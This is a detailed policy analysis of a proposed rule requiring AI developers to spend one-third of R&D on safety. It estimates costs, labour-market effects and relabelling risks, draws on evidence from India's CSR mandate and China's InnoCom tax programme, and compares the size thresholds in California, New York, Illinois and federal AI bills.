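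At small budgets, the timing of safety work matters more than its source. Gan starts from a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, a judgment taken from the AI Futures Project. With the 11.5 percent budget, customer-funded safety work at a constant share lowers that chance to 57.7 percent. Doing more of the work early lowers it to 51 percent for the same loss of service, because early knowledge protects against all later risks and early customers give up less capable models. Letting the regulator cut capability research as well lowers the chance by less than one more percentage point. A fixed legal share would rule out this kind of schedule unless developers exceeded the minimum early on.

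### Who would pay

Gan's regulator chooses the allocation that gives the most safety for a given loss of service, whereas a developer facing a legal minimum would choose the one that costs its owners least. The model has no prices and gives the developer no goals of its own, so its results cannot be used to predict that choice.

The two choices could easily diverge because of how customers respond to price. Gan cites estimates that raising the price of tokens, the fragments of text by which developers usually bill, by 1 percent reduces short-run demand by slightly more than 1 percent. Suppose the figure is 1.1 percent. If the reference developer then cut customers' compute from 45 units to 25, it could raise prices by about 71 percent and lose only about 5 percent of its revenue. This gives the developer a reason to cut customers' compute. But demand this unresponsive also suggests that customers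 lose a lot when capacity shrinks, which is a reason for a regulator to protect them.

That calculation applies a short-run estimate to a very large change, and it works best if all developers raise prices together. If only one developer had to comply, its customers could switch to another. Customers might not notice an increase, because prices have been falling. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic says its September model, Opus 5.5, cut the cost per task by about 40 percent compared with Opus 5. Anthropic could pass on part of the rule's cost by making the next cut smaller, or by tightening usage limits, since demand already exceeds its capacity.

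Investors could absorb the cost if the developer could buy enough compute. Complying with an R&D-based rule without cutting anything would have cost Anthropic about $2.4 billion more in the first half of 2026. That would have raised its operating loss from the $693 million that The Indian Express reports to about $3.1 billion, but $2.4 billion is less than 2 percent of its cash and short-term investments. Finding enough chips would be harder. When Anthropic needs more compute than it has booked, it buys short-term capacity at a higher price per unit, so making up the gap quickly would cost more than $2.4 billion.

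Chip suppliers would probably gain a little or see no change. If developers only moved existing compute from capability work to safety, they would buy the same number of chips. If they bought extra compute, the reference developer would need 20 percent more under an R&D base. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a 20 percent increase at all of them would have added less than 10 percent to world demand. Their share is growing, so the same percentage increase would move prices more in a few years.

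Anthropic cannot cancel most of its supply contracts, so it would still owe most of its suppliers if it cut its whole research budget. The main exception is a deal with SpaceXAI worth up to $120.5 billion, which either side can end on 90 days' notice once the initial periods expire in early 2027. This makes SpaceXAI, a rival developer that also rents out chips, one of the suppliers most exposed to a fall in Anthropic's research spending.

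### Whether money can quickly buy more safety research

The costs considered so far are for compute, but safety research also needs people, and extra money may raise researchers' pay instead of increasing their number. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found this effect in American wage data. Most R&D spending at the time went to salaries, and the supply of researchers responded little to pay, so a significant part of any increase in government funding went to higher wages. Goolsbee estimated that, because of this effect, conventional measures of the benefits of R&D policy may be 30 to 50 percent too high. The higher wages also made research more expensive for companies that received no government money.

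Differences in pay between engineering fields support this explanation. Postrel recounts in *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* that defence-related spending had a major effect on the pay of aeronautical and electrical engineers, while civil and mining engineers, who did little defence work, missed out. A general rise in engineers' pay would not have produced that difference.

Other reviews are more favourable to public funding. ITIF's *Five Free Market Myths About Increasing Federal Research Funding* (2021) cites a World Bank working paper that found government funding significantly increased R&D investment. It also cites reviewers of more than 60 articles who knew of no systematic quantitative study showing that public science had a negative effect in the life sciences. But investment measured in dollars rises even when the money goes into higher wages. The reviews are good evidence that public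 research is worth having, but weaker evidence of how much more research an extra dollar buys within a year or two.

A safety rule would raise demand for a much smaller profession than the ones Goolsbee studied. The Glass.ai count found only 373 full-time safety staff at four leading developers. If the reference developer keeps its R&D budget constant, the one-third rule multiplies its safety spending by 3.7. Increasing the safety staff at the four developers by the same factor would require about 1,000 more people, or more if they currently employ more than 373.

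Nobody appears to publish reliable figures on safety researchers' pay, let alone on how many more people would enter the field if it rose. The range of outcomes is wide:

| Rise in the number of researchers for a 1% rise in pay | Number of researchers | Pay per researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.5 times | 2.4 times |
| 1% | 1.9 times | 1.9 times |
| 3% | 2.6 times | 1.4 times |

Each row assumes that the safety payroll grows to 3.7 times its previous size and that the supply of staff responds to pay at the same rate throughout the increase. In the first row, a developer would report almost four times as much spending on safety staff while employing only 50% more people. It could also comply partly by giving raises to its existing staff. Universities, charities and government institutes would have to match the new salaries or lose staff, so some of the developers' recruits would have moved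 from safety work elsewhere.

The supply of safety researchers may respond better than supply did in the defence industry, because the rule would free some of the people it needs. A developer that cuts capability work by 27 percent would have less for its experienced machine-learning researchers to do, and many of their skills carry over to safety, so the total number of researchers would not need to change, at least at first. But someone who is good at training models may need a year or more to become good at finding hidden flaws in them, and experienced supervisors would be scarce in the meantime. In *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, Romer (2001) considered which of the two policy should act on. A spending minimum only raises demand, so it would work better alongside money for training researchers.

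Developers can also spend on compute. Goolsbee's premise that salaries make up most R&D spending doesn't fit a company such as Anthropic, whose largest expense is computing. More compute lets a small safety team run larger experiments and test more models, but a team with too few ideas or too little time to read the results will gain less. Under Gan's untested assumption about diminishing returns, raising safety from 5 to 18.3 units speeds up learning by 46 percent, and raising it to 33.3 speeds it up by 79 percent.

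Automated research could let compute do more of the work that staff do now. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems. Its engineers shipped about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* (2026), which adds that the real productivity gain is unclear. In the July week, safety's share of Anthropic's AI-driven research was double its share of all the company's research, so safety teams seem able to use these tools.

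Using AI systems to do safety research is the most plausible way to spend several times as much on safety within a year without mostly raising salaries. But one of the questions in safety research is whether the AI system doing the work can be trusted, so people still have to check the answers that matter, and experienced reviewers are scarce. The same tools also speed up capability work, so they don't by themselves help safety research catch up.

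### What safer models earn back

Developers recover some of the cost because customers pay more for safer models. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a developer that sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency suffers the damage. The agency will therefore pay more for a model that makes fewer such mistakes, so the developer profits from safety even if it is not liable itself.

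In Tsoy's model, the developer pays for safety training before negotiating fees, and the businesses keep part of the gain, so the developer may spend less on safety than would be best for the industry as a whole. The businesses generally spend more than would maximise their combined profit, because each wants an advantage over its competitors. A legal minimum can correct the developer's underspending, but Tsoy finds that a strict one reduces profits and might slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market.

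In this model, the developer's safety training and the businesses' own training are partly interchangeable, so a rule that made developers do more would probably lead some businesses to do less and save money. The developer could take some of that saving by raising its fees. A higher price per token would make businesses use the AI less, but a higher flat subscription fee would not, as long as they kept subscribing.

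There is little evidence of how much customers will pay for safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that businesses want models that are easily controlled and understood, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), though he has an obvious interest in saying so. Anthropic's revenue has grown enormously, but it also sells some of the most capable models. Its growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, which thezvi links to a period when its models compared less well with its rivals' in practical use. That suggests customers care at least as much about performance as about safety.

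Customers also have little reason to pay for protection against harm to other people. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that markets encourage care most where accidents hurt the people who buy the product, and much less where a catastrophe would mainly hurt outsiders. Safety research also has high upfront costs, and a developer that pays for it keeps only part of the benefit because competitors can use much of what the developer learns. Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks.

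A developer free to choose would begin with the safety work that customers value, such as making a model reliable and keeping it from giving unqualified advice. If the law counted all of that work, the developer might recover much of its extra spending. Research on keeping control of highly capable systems would bring in much less revenue, so if the law counted only that research, most of the cost would fall on investors and the budget for capability work.

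## Checking the forecast against spending shares already required by law

The calculations so far assume that developers below the required share really raise their safety spending to that level, and that the rule doesn't affect developers already above it. Nobody has yet required AI companies to spend a fixed share on safety, but India and China have attached legal consequences to other spending shares, and economists have measured how firms responded. India tells its larger firms to spend 2 percent of profit on social causes. China cuts taxes for firms whose R&D spending exceeds a set share of sales.

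### India's 2 percent rule

Section 135 of India's Companies Act 2013 covers any firm with net worth above 5 billion rupees (about $77 million), yearly sales above 10 billion rupees ($154 million), or yearly net profit above 50 million rupees ($770,000). The profit threshold brings in the most firms. Covered firms must spend at least 2 percent of their average pre-tax profit over the past three years on corporate social responsibility (CSR), which includes education, health, the environment and the arts. Spending in the normal course of business does not count toward the 2 percent. A similar exclusion in an AI law would rule out much of the reliability work that developers do to please customers.

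India's spending requirement was originally "comply or explain". A firm had to set up a board committee and publish a CSR policy, but it could spend less than 2 percent if it gave reasons. A firm that gave no reasons faced a fine of 10,000 rupees for the first day and 1,000 for each further day, or less than $6,000 over a year. India later made the rule stricter.

The rule took effect in the financial year ending in March 2015. In *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (working paper 2016, journal article 2018), Dharmapala and Khanna compared that year with the previous one at the 55 of India's 100 largest firms that had complete figures and no losses in either year.

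| Firms' CSR spending in 2014 | Number of firms | Average share of profit, 2014 | Average share of profit, 2015 | Total, 2014 (billion rupees) | Total, 2015 (billion rupees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2% of profit | 45 | 0.8% | 1.5% | 14.1 | 22.6 |
| 2% of profit or more | 10 | 2.7% | 2.2% | 16.4 | 13.0 |

Total spending rose by about 16 percent. The ten generous firms had accounted for more than half of the 2014 total, so their cuts offset about 40 percent of the increase at the other 45 firms.

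The rule also seems to have led many firms to start spending. Using data on nearly 4,000 firms of all sizes, Dharmapala and Khanna estimate that it made covered firms about 33 percentage points more likely to report any CSR spending. This evidence is weaker, because most firms had no duty to report such spending before 2015 and the estimate counts firms that reported nothing as having spent nothing. Some firms may just have started reporting what they were already spending.

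Even the largest firms often explained a shortfall instead of spending the full 2 percent. Of 53 with usable data, only about a third spent 2 percent or more in the first year. Nearly all the others explained why they hadn't, typically saying that the rule was new or that they had not had time to find worthy causes. Two years after the law took effect, 37 of the 100 largest firms were still below 2 percent, according to Columbia Business School.

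The 45 firms closed 58 percent of the gap between their old average and the required 2 percent. If the reference developer closed the same fraction of its gap under a one-third rule, its safety share of R&D would rise from 9.1 percent to about 23 percent, and the surcharge on capability work would be 18 percent instead of 36 percent. This estimate is probably optimistic for a comply-or-explain rule, because explaining becomes more attractive as compliance costs rise. An Indian firm at the average had to spend another 1.2 percent of its profit, while the developer would have to shift almost a quarter of its R&D budget to safety.

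### Whether the floor became a target

The ten generous firms might have cut their spending even without the rule. A firm that spends unusually much in one year often spends less in the next, and the rule covered every large firm, so none could serve as a comparison. Dharmapala and Khanna tested for this by dividing the 45 lower spenders into those above and below 1 percent of profit, roughly the typical share in 2014. If firms were only returning to their usual spending, those above 1 percent should have cut theirs, but they raised it by about 0.4 percentage points.

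That test leaves out the ten firms that cut their spending, so it provides little evidence about them. The change in the distribution of CSR shares is better evidence. Shares were widely spread in 2014, but in 2015 they clustered sharply at 2 percent, with firms moving there from both above and below. Chance would not explain a cluster at the share set by the statute, though ten firms over two years is still a very small sample.

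Rajgopal and Tantri (2023), in *Does a Government Mandate Crowd Out Voluntary Corporate Social Responsibility?*, also found that firms which had spent voluntarily before the mandate cut back afterwards. Columbia Business School reports that an early version of their paper put the drop at 67 percent, far more than the fall of about a fifth, relative to profit, at Dharmapala and Khanna's ten firms. Most large firms below 2 percent had also been spending something voluntarily, and on average they increased it. Both studies found that some voluntary spenders cut back, but they differ on how many did and by how much.

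Dharmapala and Khanna suggest several reasons for the retreat, including signalling. A firm that spends 4 percent of profit on good causes stands out when its rivals spend nothing. Once they all spend 2 percent, it might need to spend 8 percent to stand out as clearly, and it may decide that the reputation isn't worth the money. Rajgopal and Tantri's results fit this account, because the firms that used to spend voluntarily also increased their advertising, as they might if they had lost another way of building their reputations.

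Firms may also have anchored on the statutory number. Dharmapala and Khanna point to a 1993 American law that limited the tax deduction for an executive's salary to $1 million, after which some firms that had paid their chief executives less raised their salaries to that amount. Or the law may have led firms to treat CSR as a compliance task rather than a cause. An Indian executive quoted in a Columbia Business School research brief (2022) said boards now asked of an activity, "does it count as CSR and does it meet the legal requirements".

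A one-third rule would at first give developers little opportunity to cut safety spending to the legal minimum, since no leading developer seems to spend close to one-third under an ordinary definition of safety work. A lower floor would be riskier. If the law required 10 percent and a developer spending 12 percent cut back to the minimum, it would do about a sixth less safety work on the same R&D budget. A very broad definition of safety work could have the same effect under a one-third rule.

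The anchor could matter more as models grow more dangerous, because a developer that might have gone well beyond one-third could treat the legal figure as enough. Safety spending would also lose its value as a signal for a company that presents itself as safety-minded, as Anthropic does, once the law brings its rivals up to the same share. But unlike an Indian manufacturer donating to a school, a developer would have reasons to exceed the legal minimum, because a safety team also protects it from its own models.

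### The cost to Indian shareholders

Investors expected the Indian rule to cost firms at least as much as it made them spend. A news report on 6 August 2010 disclosed the 2 percent rate and the firm-size thresholds, while the government still planned a strict mandate. Dharmapala and Khanna measured how much each firm's share-price change over the surrounding seven trading days differed from the change predicted by the general market. They then compared firms just above the 50-million-rupee profit threshold with firms just below it, because the two groups should have been alike in most other ways.

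The covered firms lost 3.3 percent of their value relative to the others, or 2.6 percent by a simpler method. Both estimates are just short of statistical significance by the usual standard. The same test at profit levels where the law drew no line showed almost no difference.

A firm that must give up 2 percent of its profit every year and gets nothing back should lose about 2 percent of its value, before any tax relief. The actual loss was larger, which suggests that CSR earned these firms very little. The loss beyond 2 percent may reflect the cost of committees, consultants and disclosure. Dharmapala and Khanna roughly estimate such costs at 1 percent of a firm's value, even for a firm that spent nothing on CSR.

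Manchiraju and Rajgopal (2017), in *Does Corporate Social Responsibility (CSR) Create Shareholder Value?*, combined the same two methods and found that share prices fell by an average of 4.1 percent at firms the law forced to spend. They used fewer firms and somewhat different dates. *Who Benefits from Mandatory CSR?* also reports a loss of value, even after allowing for earlier voluntary spending, and finds that industrial and capital-heavy firms were among those hurt.

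These results predict that a one-third rule would lower the value of the developers it binds, but they are a poor guide to how much. India's rule exempts firms that make a loss. Anthropic made an operating loss in the first half of 2026, so it would have owed little or nothing under a rule based on profit. A rule based on R&D would instead take the most from a developer when it was investing most heavily. The administrative costs that burdened a firm with $770,000 of profit would also matter little to a leading developer.

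The main burden on AI developers could be slower progress on capabilities, which Indian firms never faced. A charitable donation does not take engineers away from a firm's next product, but if the required share is based on R&D spending, safety work uses the same chips and researchers as capability work. Investors would therefore consider the slower progress as well as the extra spending, though the slowdown might matter much less to them if every serious rival had to slow down too. The Indian estimates cannot be used to test this because they compare firms covered by the law with firms that were not.

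### China's tax cut for research spending

China's InnoCom programme cuts the profit tax from the standard 25 percent to 15 percent for firms that qualify as high-tech enterprises. From 2008, the R&D spending needed to qualify was 6 percent of sales for firms selling less than 50 million yuan a year (about $7.75 million), 4 percent for those selling between 50 million and 200 million, and 3 percent for larger firms. A firm also had to employ enough graduates, sell enough high-tech products and pass a special audit.

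The lower rate applies to the firm's whole profit, so a small increase in R&D spending that takes a firm over the threshold can save it a lot of tax. A firm with sales of 300 million yuan and a profit of 30 million that spends 2 percent of sales on R&D would have to spend another 3 million yuan a year to reach 3 percent, and the tax cut would save it about the same amount. Anything the extra research earned would be a gain. If the same firm were already at 2.9 percent, it would save 3 million yuan by spending another 300,000.

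Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, examined the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. They measured the programme's effect from the way firms gathered just above the lines:

1. They sorted firms by R&D as a share of sales and counted how many fell into each narrow band.
2. They set aside the bands around the line, where the tax cut could have changed what firms did, and fitted a smooth curve to the rest.
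3. They used the curve to estimate how many firms would have been in each of those bands without the programme. They chose the width of the gap so that the firms missing below the line matched the surplus above it.
4. They compared the average R&D share that firms reported in the gap with the average that the curve implied.

In 2011, reported R&D in the affected range was higher than it would otherwise have been by 10 percent at small firms, 17 percent at medium firms and 25 percent at large ones. The thresholds almost certainly caused this, because firms in each size group clustered at their own group's threshold and not at the other two. Large foreign-owned firms, which already paid low taxes before 2008, did not cluster until a reform removed that advantage, and then they clustered at 3 percent.

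### How much of the increase was real

Some of the new research was reported but never done. Chinese accounting rules count R&D as an administrative expense, alongside office salaries, travel and equipment. Chen and colleagues found that these other administrative expenses dropped abruptly at the point where firms qualified for the tax cut. At large firms the drop was 0.8 percent of sales, or about a quarter of the R&D they needed to report. The obvious explanation is that firms had relabeled ordinary office costs as R&D.

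Chen and colleagues found no sign that firms understated their sales or shifted other kinds of expense. China's value-added tax leaves a trail of invoices with a firm's business partners, which makes inventing spending or hiding income hard and relabelling a real cost much safer. Some of the drop might also reflect better bookkeeping, or a real shift of money from administration to research. To allow for this, they treated a quarter of the drop as real, which barely changed their other estimates.

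To measure relabelling, they built a model of firms that can reach the threshold by doing more research, relabelling, or both, and fitted it to data for large firms. Firms that responded to the programme relabelled, on average, 24.2 percent of the R&D they reported. The figure was 4.3 percent for a firm at the tenth percentile and 42.3 percent for one at the ninetieth. Real R&D also rose, by 16.4 percent at the median firm. Doubling real R&D would raise a firm's productivity by about 9 percent.

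The 24.2 percent is a share of all reported R&D, so the relabelled share of the increase is larger. If a firm reports 100 yuan of R&D, about 76 are real. If real R&D has risen by 16.4 percent, it was about 65 yuan before. Reported R&D has therefore risen by about 35 yuan, of which about 24 are relabelled. This estimate is rough because it combines an average with a median, but it suggests that relabelling accounts for roughly two-thirds of the increase.

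### Relabelling under a one-third rule

For the reference developer, relabelling would mean reporting capability work as safety. The next table assumes that the developer keeps its R&D at 55 units and reports one-third of them, or 18.3, as safety. The last column uses Gan's equation with a research elasticity of 0.5.

| Relabelling | Real safety work | Real capability work | Change in capability work | Delay |
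|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3 | 36.7 | −27% | 1.8 months |
| 24.2% of all reported safety work | 13.9 | 41.1 | −18% | 1.1 months |
| Two-thirds of the reported increase | 9.4 | 45.6 | −9% | 0.5 months |

Even in the last row, real safety work nearly doubles from its original 5 units, so relabelling on the Chinese scale would weaken the rule but still leave it with some effect. Relabelling would take away more of the delay than of the safety research, so it would matter more to a legislature that mostly wanted to slow development than to one that wanted more safety research.

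AI developers would probably relabel more than the Chinese firms did. A one-third share of Anthropic's R&D compute in the first half of 2026 would have come to about 12 percent of its sales. China asked large firms to spend only 3 percent of sales, and that covered all their R&D, most of which served their own products. Participation in the Chinese programme was also voluntary. In 2011, about half of the large firms that could have responded, and four-fifths of the small ones, did not. Those that did were more productive and could expand research at lower cost. In the model, firms that find research harder to expand relabel a larger share of it, and a compulsory rule would also cover developers of this kind, which could stay out of a voluntary programme.

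The boundary between safety and capability spending is also harder to enforce. An auditor can, at least in principle, tell a travel bill from a laboratory bill, but a single training run may serve both safety and capability work. Computer logs can show that the run took place, as invoices did for Chinese expenses, but not what it was for.

Close auditing is the main reason to expect less relabelling. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, a programme like InnoCom outperforms an ordinary R&D tax credit when firms can easily relabel, because inspectors can concentrate on the few firms that claim it. The credit performs as well if better enforcement cuts relabelling to about 14 percent of reported R&D. If a law covered only a handful of frontier developers, regulators could scrutinise each one far more closely than China scrutinised its thousands of manufacturers. The estimated cost of relabelling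 also rises steeply as firms do more of it, which suggests that auditors would catch large overstatements more readily than small ones.

India may have had a similar problem. *Beyond disclosure* raises the possibility that firms with no interest in CSR would comply in form only, for instance by steering money to projects that benefited their own managers. Dharmapala and Khanna also found that covered firms became less likely to report any advertising, so some may have paid for CSR by cutting their advertising budgets. A developer could likewise fund its required share by cutting product testing or other protective work that the law did not count. The auditor would see safety spending rise, but part of the increase would only replace the work that was cut.

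The Chinese productivity gains do not carry over to a safety share, because the extra research in China improved the firms' own products and so earned back part of its cost. Much of the benefit of safety research would go to people outside the company. Some Chinese research also has such spillovers, and without them, Chen and colleagues calculate, InnoCom would leave the country slightly worse off, almost entirely because firms spend real resources on getting certified and on relabelling. A safety share would cause the same kind of waste, and the case for it depends even more on benefits to others.

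### Predictions an analyst could check

Developers below the required share should raise their spending to about that level and then stop, while any that start above it should gradually cut theirs. There are so few developers that several reporting 33 or 34 percent would be obvious without statistical analysis. The forecast would be wrong if developers below the line stayed where they were, or if those above it kept raising their shares. Checking whether developers above the line cut back requires figures from before the law. Dharmapala and Khanna could see that India's more generous firms reduced their social spending only because the securities regulator had already made the 100 largest firms report it. An AI law could require a year or two of audited reports before the minimum took effect.

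Relabelling is likely to make up at least a quarter of reported safety work unless auditing is unusually strict. In China, relabelling was suspected because firms' reported office costs dropped suddenly where research spending reached exactly 3 percent of sales, and genuine research gave them no reason to cut office costs at that point. A similar drop in capability work would not be evidence of relabelling here, because a developer that complied honestly on a fixed budget would also have to cut that work. An auditor could instead sample projects from after the law and classify them by the rules the developer used before it. If the developer reported a safety share of 33 percent but the share was 25 percent under the old rules, the other 8 points would be relabelling. The auditor would need a copy of the old rules from before the developer had a reason to rewrite them.

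Developers' market value should fall when investors first learn the rate and who must pay it, which may be years before the law takes effect. In India, the measurable fall came three years before Parliament passed the Act. For Senator Becker's bill, the date to watch is when a text stating the percentage is published. The test will be crude, because there may be no similar companies just below the threshold and AI is only part of the business at companies such as Google's parent, Alphabet. A small fall would also be hard to interpret, because investors might think that safety work pays for itself or that a rule binding every rival does little harm to any of them, or they might expect developers to reach one-third by relabeling other spending as safety.

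## Comparing the burden on large, small and new developers

A one-third rule requires the same proportion from every developer, which is the main reason to think it would treat large and small developers alike. A law requiring every developer to spend $500 million a year on safety would barely affect the largest but would force most small ones to close. Under a one-third rule, two developers that start with 9.1 percent of R&D in safety, like the reference developer, face the same 36.4 percent surcharge on capability work, even if one is 500 times the size of the other.

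This works only if everything about the rule grows in step with a developer's budget, and several things don't.

### Where equal percentages are unequal

A developer under a spending rule has to sort its spending into categories, pay an auditor and deal with the regulator, even before it funds any extra safety research. Nobody appears to have estimated what this would cost. Suppose it costs every developer $3 million a year, and that each pays this out of its existing R&D budget and splits the rest two to one between capability work and safety.

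| R&D budget | Compliance cost as share of budget | Extra safety spending | Cut in capability work |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | 0.01% | $7.3 billion | 27% |
| $1.2 billion | 0.25% | $290 million | 27% |
| $60 million | 5% | $13.5 million | 30% |

The smallest developer bears the largest proportional burden, but it would have to cut capability work by 27 percent even if compliance were free. The gap between large and small developers may be narrower than this, because a developer with a $30 billion budget has far more training runs to classify and would probably pay more than $3 million. It could also be wider. If compliance cost the smallest developer $10 million, that would take a sixth of its budget.

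A legislature could let developers count compliance costs towards the required third. The smallest developer would then cut capability work by 27 percent, like the others, but would have $17 million left for safety research instead of $19 million.

Safety findings are also worth more to a developer with more models and more customers. A technique for catching a kind of error costs the same to discover whether the developer uses it on one model or ten. Suppose a $10 million project makes models reliable enough to raise sales by 0.1 percent. A developer with $30 billion in sales gains $30 million, and one with $1 billion gains $1 million. If the large developer recovered half of its extra safety spending this way and the small one recovered a tenth, their surcharges would fall from 36 percent to about 18 and 33 percent, respectively. Small developers can partly make up for this by reading what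 the large ones publish, but doing so doesn't reduce the share they must spend.

Diversified companies also have more ways to allocate their costs than companies that only develop AI. Alphabet runs data centres, security teams and legal departments that serve many products besides AI, and someone has to decide how much of their cost counts as AI safety spending. If a company with a $30 billion AI research budget attributed $1 billion of shared security costs to safety, it would meet a tenth of its $10 billion requirement without doing anything new. It could also move $3 billion of research into a product division outside the base used to calculate the requirement, which would lower the requirement by another $1 billion.

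The rule most favors developers that copy. Suppose a leader spends $10 billion on capability work to reach a level of performance that a follower later reaches for $1 billion by imitating the leader's methods or training on its outputs. With the reference safety share, their full costs are $11 billion and $1.1 billion before the rule, and $15 billion and $1.5 billion after it. Both developers' costs rise by the same percentage, but the amount the follower saves by copying grows from $9.9 billion to $13.5 billion. The follower's model may be just as dangerous as the leader's.

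Legislators have found it hard to regulate models that copy larger ones. An early version of New York's frontier law covered models distilled from larger ones, meaning trained to imitate them, if the compute cost at least $5 million. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, links that provision to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reportedly cost only $6 million, though the total compute behind it seems to have been much greater. New York dropped the provision, and CSIS suggests this was partly because other techniques could also produce small, powerful models.

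### Where existing laws draw the line

The usual way to protect small developers is to exempt them. No American law yet requires AI developers to spend a fixed share on safety, but several define a large AI developer for other purposes, and Becker could borrow their definitions.

California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) sets developers' duties according to training compute and revenue. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations is a "frontier developer" and must publish basic information about new models and report serious incidents. Heavier duties, such as following a published plan for managing catastrophic risk, apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The legislature said it aimed to avoid burdening smaller companies "behind the frontier".

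In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) analysis proposed a $100 million revenue threshold to spare small startups. A later analysis by the same committee records that the bill's authors raised the threshold to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits, both to answer opponents' concerns.

New York then replaced an earlier compute-based test in its RAISE Act with the same $500 million figure, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The act also exempts academic research and makes large developers pay assessments that fund its oversight, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The Illinois General Assembly used the same two tests in SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures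 Act*, and added an annual independent audit that starts in 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a pending bill, would instead sort developers mainly by what they spend on developing AI. An earlier federal draft used a threshold of $500 million in revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Anthropic (2026) has proposed a lower compute threshold and a choice of two financial tests.

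| Measure | Training compute | Size test for the heavier duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million revenue in the previous calendar year | Enacted September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million revenue in the previous calendar year | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million revenue in the previous calendar year | Takes effect January 2027 |
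| FRONTIER Act, "large" | Over 10^26 | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI development spending, both over 36 months | Pending in the House |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" | Over 10^26 | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI development spending, both over 36 months | Pending in the House |
| Anthropic's proposal | Over 10^25 | Over $500 million AI revenue or over $1 billion AI R&D spending, per year | Published June 2026 |

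The federal thresholds could still change. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, is reworking it and may go ahead without the other sponsor, according to a *Politico* report described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

These tests differ mainly in how they treat well-funded laboratories that sell little or nothing. A laboratory that spends $2 billion a year on research and has no customers would not face the heavier duties in any of the three states or under the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's proposal would cover it because high spending alone is enough. The FRONTIER Act would also cover it once its sales passed $50 million over three years, an average of about $17 million a year.

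None of the tests would cover the developer with a $60 million budget. It probably couldn't afford a training run of 10^26 operations, since the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 paired that amount of compute with a cost of at least $100 million. Its budget is also far below both the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold and Anthropic's. A spending rule that copied any of these thresholds would therefore exempt this developer from spending the $3 million that 5 percent of its budget would require. The developer with $1.2 billion would exceed both spending thresholds, but its status under the state laws would depend on its sales.

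A compute test on its own would cover more and more companies as chips improved. CSIS reports that Epoch AI estimated there were three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026 and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. That is probably an undercount, because developers rarely disclose the compute behind their best models. Analysts expect about 30 models above 10^26 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. California will review its definitions every year from 2027. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, even if dangerous models became cheap to build.

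### The jump at the threshold

An exemption protects developers below the threshold, but those that cross it face a sudden increase in required safety spending. Suppose a one-third rule applies to developers spending at least $1 billion a year on R&D. Just below the threshold, a developer with the reference safety share spends $909 million on capability work and $91 million on safety. When it reaches the threshold, it must spend $333 million on safety, so it has to move $242 million from capability work.

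To keep its $909 million of capability work, the developer would have to raise its total R&D budget to $1.36 billion. A developer that would otherwise spend between $1 billion and $1.36 billion can therefore do more capability work for less money by staying just under the $1 billion threshold. Within that range, only a developer that placed a high value on the extra safety research would choose to cross it.

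A revenue threshold can produce a much larger jump in required spending, because a developer's research budget may have little to do with its sales. A developer with $5 billion of R&D and sales just under a $500 million threshold would have to spend another $1.2 billion on safety, more than twice its yearly revenue, once its sales passed that threshold. It would have a strong reason to delay a product or give it away to stay below it.

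Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports that critics of SB 53 already worry about companies keeping their compute or revenue just below the law's thresholds. The worry seems overdone for SB 53 itself, since few companies would turn away sales to avoid publishing a safety plan. A required spending share that applied at the same thresholds would give companies a much stronger reason to stay small.

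French labour law offers some of the best evidence on how firms behave near size thresholds. A French firm that reaches 50 employees must take on duties such as setting up a works council and a health and safety committee. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found unusually many just below 50 employees and unusually few just above. Using a model in which more capable managers run larger firms, they estimated that the duties held many firms back even though they cost only as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labour. They put the total loss at 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if French wages could fall freely to absorb the cost.

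*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) found that firms just below the threshold were also less likely to innovate, and that when demand for their products rose, they responded with less innovation than other firms. In a model fitted to these data, the rules lowered total innovation by 5 to 6 percent, mostly because individual firms did less research. The loss was confined to incremental improvements. A firm gains little from a small improvement that takes it from 49 employees to 52, while a firm with a breakthrough expects to grow so far past 50 that the threshold hardly matters.

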